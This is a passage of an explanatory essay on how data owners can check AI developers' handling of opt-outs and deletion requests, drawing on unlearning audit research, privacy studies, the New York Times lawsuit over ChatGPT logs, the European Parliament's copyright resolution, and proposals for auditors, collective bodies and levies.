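β ≥ min(κ, 1) × (1 − α − α′)

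α is the probability that a cheating developer passes the audit, and α′ is the probability that an honest one fails. β measures how much better than chance the auditor can tell whether a particular person's record remains in the data. κ is larger for records that affect the model much as the deleted ones do.

For requests covering up to a tenth of the data, Tang and colleagues found κ of at least about 0.2 for the most exposed record. If both error rates are 5%, β is at least 0.18, which would raise an auditor's accuracy from 50% to at least 59%. For most records, κ was close to zero.

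The proof requires a convex loss, so Tang and colleagues also tested 128 neural networks trained on shopping records and 32 trained on small pictures, and saw the same pattern. Asking more questions helped the auditor both catch partial unlearning and identify other people's records. Adding noise to the answers did not improve the trade-off, because the auditor could compensate by asking more questions. Cisco Research funded the work, and one of the three researchers works at Cisco.

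The result is a good reason to bind auditors to confidentiality, but a weak reason to refuse audits. It matters a great deal for hospital records and much less for pictures that anyone can find online. Both signals also weaken as the training set grows, so an auditor who queries a model trained on billions of pictures might learn nothing about any one picture, including the fisherman's.

A deletion request can also expose the person who makes it. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) assumed an attacker who can query a classifier before and after it is retrained without one record. The attacker submits that record to both versions and passes the two sets of probabilities to a second classifier, which has been trained on practice models to recognize deletions. On one type of model, this attack reached an AUC of 0.89, while an ordinary membership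 test did no better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.5. If a patient withdraws from a dataset about a disease, the attack could reveal their diagnosis.

Chen and colleagues found that the attack fails if the service returns only its final answer, without probabilities. But owners need those probabilities for most tests of whether a developer used their work, so a developer that hides them protects the patient but also takes evidence away from the photographer.

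Language models have a similar problem. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) reports that a strong test could still identify more than 70% of supposedly unlearned texts, with an error rate below 0.1%, and that unlearning itself leaks which texts had been in the training data.

Deleting some people's data can also expose the people whose data remains. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), a Google Research study, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues used a membership test to find the 5,000 pictures that were easiest to detect in a training set of 50,000 small pictures. They removed those and retrained. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the share of the other 45,000 pictures that the test detected rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. Removing 5,000 random pictures had no such effect.

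Carlini and colleagues attribute this to unusual pictures partly hiding other, slightly less unusual ones. In one case, removing ten selected pictures raised the test's accuracy on another picture from 66% to 81%. Someone who controls the right pictures could therefore request their deletion to expose somebody else. Better unlearning methods would not solve this problem, because the researchers had retrained the networks from scratch. However, the detection rates were low in absolute terms, and the networks were small.

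Some developers promise contributors a limit on such exposure through *differential privacy*, which adds noise during training so that including one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about e^ε. With ε = 1, a test that wrongly flags 1% of records outside the training data can correctly flag a given training record at most about 2.7% of the time. In *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*, Gu, He and Chen (2025) tested whether this limit still holds after a developer edits a model to remove records. In some cases the edit increased the risk to the records that stayed, so a developer that grants some contributors' removal requests could break its promise to the rest.

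Withdrawals may also make a model worse for particular groups, though the evidence for this is more indirect. Carlini and colleagues cite research arguing that models have to memorize rare examples to handle rare cases well. If owners withdraw many pictures of one region's traditional dress, an image generator will probably draw that dress less accurately, including for people from the region who never objected. Unlearning can also damage what a model learned from similar material, as it did in the Hubble experiments.

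### Twenty million conversations

The newspapers' lawsuit against OpenAI put data owners in conflict with users. The newspapers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see what the chatbot had written, but the logs also contain what users wrote to it. A court ordered OpenAI to keep users' chats indefinitely. That obligation ended on 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025).

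The newspapers then asked for 120 million logs. OpenAI offered 20 million, which they accepted, according to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026). In October 2025 OpenAI changed its position and proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only conversations involving the plaintiffs' works. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) told users that the New York Times was demanding "20 million of your private ChatGPT conversations".

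Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order for the full sample on 5 January 2026. Conversations that don't reproduce the plaintiffs' works are still relevant because they may show whether ChatGPT competes with the newspapers. Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests, but considered them protected by the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details, and an order restricting who may see the logs. He also noted that users had given OpenAI their messages voluntarily.

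The safeguards protect users only partly. Software can remove names and addresses, but a long conversation that mentions an illness, a job and a small town may still identify the person who wrote it. OpenAI's proposal would have protected users better, but OpenAI, the accused company, would then have chosen the evidence.

In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, this time from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). An output filter can therefore increase demand for users' older conversations, because newer ones contain less evidence of copying.

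The news organizations have also asked the court to punish OpenAI. They accuse it of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. If the accusation about the tools is true, the experts who wrote their own search programs did much of that work unnecessarily.

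Critics doubt that OpenAI is the right party to defend users' privacy. If companies cared about it, "they wouldn't be collecting all this data to begin with", the lecturer Ryan Kriger said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. In August 2026, in a separate suit brought by a user, OpenAI argued that she had consented to terms allowing it to disclose her prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). That argument is legally compatible with defending users' privacy in the copyright suit, since users can accept some disclosures and not others, but OpenAI had its own reasons for taking each position.

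### What the European Parliament wants

European lawmakers have proposed to change what happens when a developer's records are missing. The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) is a resolution of 10 March, which passed by 460 votes to 71 with 88 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's own summary. It does not bind anyone. Its preamble sets out these demands:

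- Developers should provide an itemized list of every copyrighted work they used, wherever the training took place. Such a list would not count as a trade secret.
- A trusted intermediary, such as the EU's intellectual property office, could tell owners about the use of their work and check whether developers comply.
- If a developer fails to provide full transparency, courts should, under certain conditions, presume that it used the work in question. The developer could rebut this with evidence.
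- A developer that loses such a case should pay the owner's reasonable legal costs.

The European Parliament goes further for the press and wants publishers to have "full control" over AI uses of their content, including in answers based on retrieved articles, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*.

The presumption would help owners who, like the Hungarian publisher, can't show that a developer used their work. It would also change developers' incentives, because poor records, which now make it harder to sue a developer, would make it easier.

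An honest developer could fail to rebut the claim and lose because it can't rule out altered copies in its data. A small group that builds on another company's weights might be unable to rebut the claim at all because it never saw the original training data. Courts could reduce this problem by accepting a thorough search with a measured error rate as sufficient rebuttal.

Biga groups the presumption with compulsory licensing as a major barrier to data. He argues that if every owner has a veto, nobody can assemble a useful dataset, which economists call the tragedy of the anticommons. In his central scenario, keeping the opt-out instead of requiring permission would add €942 billion to EU output by 2035. This Meta-funded estimate depends on how much one expects licensing to slow AI development. It also doesn't isolate the cost of a presumption, which a developer with good records could often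 rebut without buying a license.

If every developer published such an itemized list, the fisherman's picture would become easier to find. Having the intermediary send each owner only the entries about her own work would avoid most of this privacy problem. It would not help the fisherman, because a copyright list would record his picture under the photographer's name.

In its reply, the European Commission did not commit to the presumption. It will "explore the need for complementary mechanisms" to inform owners and look into strengthening their position in court. For now, it recommends that developers voluntarily answer owners who ask about works on particular web domains.

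### Auditors, collectives and payment

An auditor with confidential access could search the complete records and report only the result. The photographer would learn whether the developer had her picture, without seeing anyone else's. In the ChatGPT case, a neutral examiner could have searched all 20 million conversations and passed on only what the newspapers needed. Developers worry about leaks of trade secrets, and owners worry about auditors who are paid by the companies they examine. A public body, or a fund that all developers pay into, could choose and pay the auditor instead.

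A collective body can act for people who couldn't afford to act alone, as GEMA did in Munich for songwriters. A collecting society can also test thousands of works together, which makes their use easier to detect, although a positive result would not show that the developer had used any particular member's work.

The members may also want different things. The society might negotiate a license while the photographer wants her pictures left out, and the fisherman isn't a member. Creators are also divided over OpenAI's training. According to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026), the court accepted 56 briefs from outside parties in November. The American writers' guilds support the plaintiffs, while Authors Alliance, another writers' organization, supports OpenAI and Microsoft. The judge has not yet decided whether the training was fair use.

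Payment could make tracing individual works unnecessary. Creative Commons proposes a levy that would support the open information ecosystem but not give individual creators a right to payment. An authority could check a developer's accounts to see whether the developer had paid, without examining any training data.

A single creator could receive very little from a levy. If it raised €1 billion and divided the money equally among the 5.85 billion pictures in LAION-5B, each picture would earn about 17 cents and the photographer's 200 pictures about €34. A levy also does nothing for someone who wanted to refuse, such as the fisherman, who asked for erasure and might only be annoyed if the photographer were paid for the picture of him.

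| Arrangement | What becomes checkable | Who can check it | What the photographer still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential auditor | Whether the records contain copies of her picture, and what the developer did with them | The auditor | Whether the auditor searched well |
| Collective body | Whether the developer used a large collection | The body's experts | Whether her own pictures were used |
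| Presumption of use | Whether the developer's records can answer her claim | A court | Whether a developer that lost had really used her picture |
| Levy | Whether the developer paid | The authority that collects it | Anything about her picture |

Another objection comes from advocates of open models such as Creative Commons, which complains that researchers and public-interest developers find it hard to establish who owns a work and whether the owner has opted out. Unlike a large company, a university group usually can't hire people to do this. Creative Commons also wants EU law to let researchers share the datasets they train on, so that others can reproduce their results. Sharing them would give outsiders a complete corpus to search, but it would also distribute more copies of works whose owners may object.

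### Whether people must be able to check for themselves

Under all these arrangements, owners have to rely on somebody else. One can argue that this isn't enough, because a system is not accountable to people who can't check whether it followed their choices. To hold a developer to account, the photographer has to be able to respond when it ignores her choice, and she can't do that if she has no way of finding out.

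The usual reply is that people routinely rely on accountable institutions without checking them personally. Shareholders rely on an auditor who examines a sample of the company's invoices, signs a report and can be sued for negligence, and on directors who can go to prison for fraud. Developers could similarly have their opt-out and deletion procedures audited and face heavy liability for false statements.

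This reply defeats the strictest version of the argument, because the photographer can learn about a violation from someone who checked on her behalf. But financial auditors can ask a company's bank to confirm a balance, while outside parties usually have no separate record of an AI training run. Even with this check available, auditors approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years. It collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion in those accounts turned out not to exist.

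Financial auditors also look for errors large enough to mislead investors and deliberately ignore small ones. The photographer's 200 pictures are about three millionths of one percent of LAION-5B. An auditor who applied the same standard could approve the developer's procedures even if all the photographer's requests had failed. An audit on behalf of data owners would therefore have to check individual requests, chosen by the owners or at random, as well as general procedures.

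Liability has a similar limit. If a developer gains G by ignoring a request, pays L if caught, and is caught with probability p, liability deters it only if

p × L > G

In the photographer's case, a million random inspections would give a 3% chance of detection, so the penalty would have to be more than 33 times the gain to deter a violation. Courts rarely award that much for a few pictures. Large claims by collective bodies would raise the penalty, L, and searches aimed at a complainant's own work would raise the chance of detection, p.

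A weaker version of the argument still holds. Someone independent can check a developer on people's behalf, but they have to be able to check individual cases, and a developer that gives a false answer has to face a real risk of being caught and punished. Some election systems go further and give each voter a receipt to confirm that the count includes their encrypted ballot, without revealing how they voted. The deletion receipts in the protocol by Eisenhofer and colleagues work similarly, though so far only for very small models.

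A developer can be accountable in this sense without giving everybody what they asked for. The newspaper's right to keep its archive might override the fisherman's request, or he might have to wait until the photographer's lawsuit ends. He could still hold the developer to account if it told him which claim had prevailed and under what rule, and if he could appeal to somebody with access to the records.
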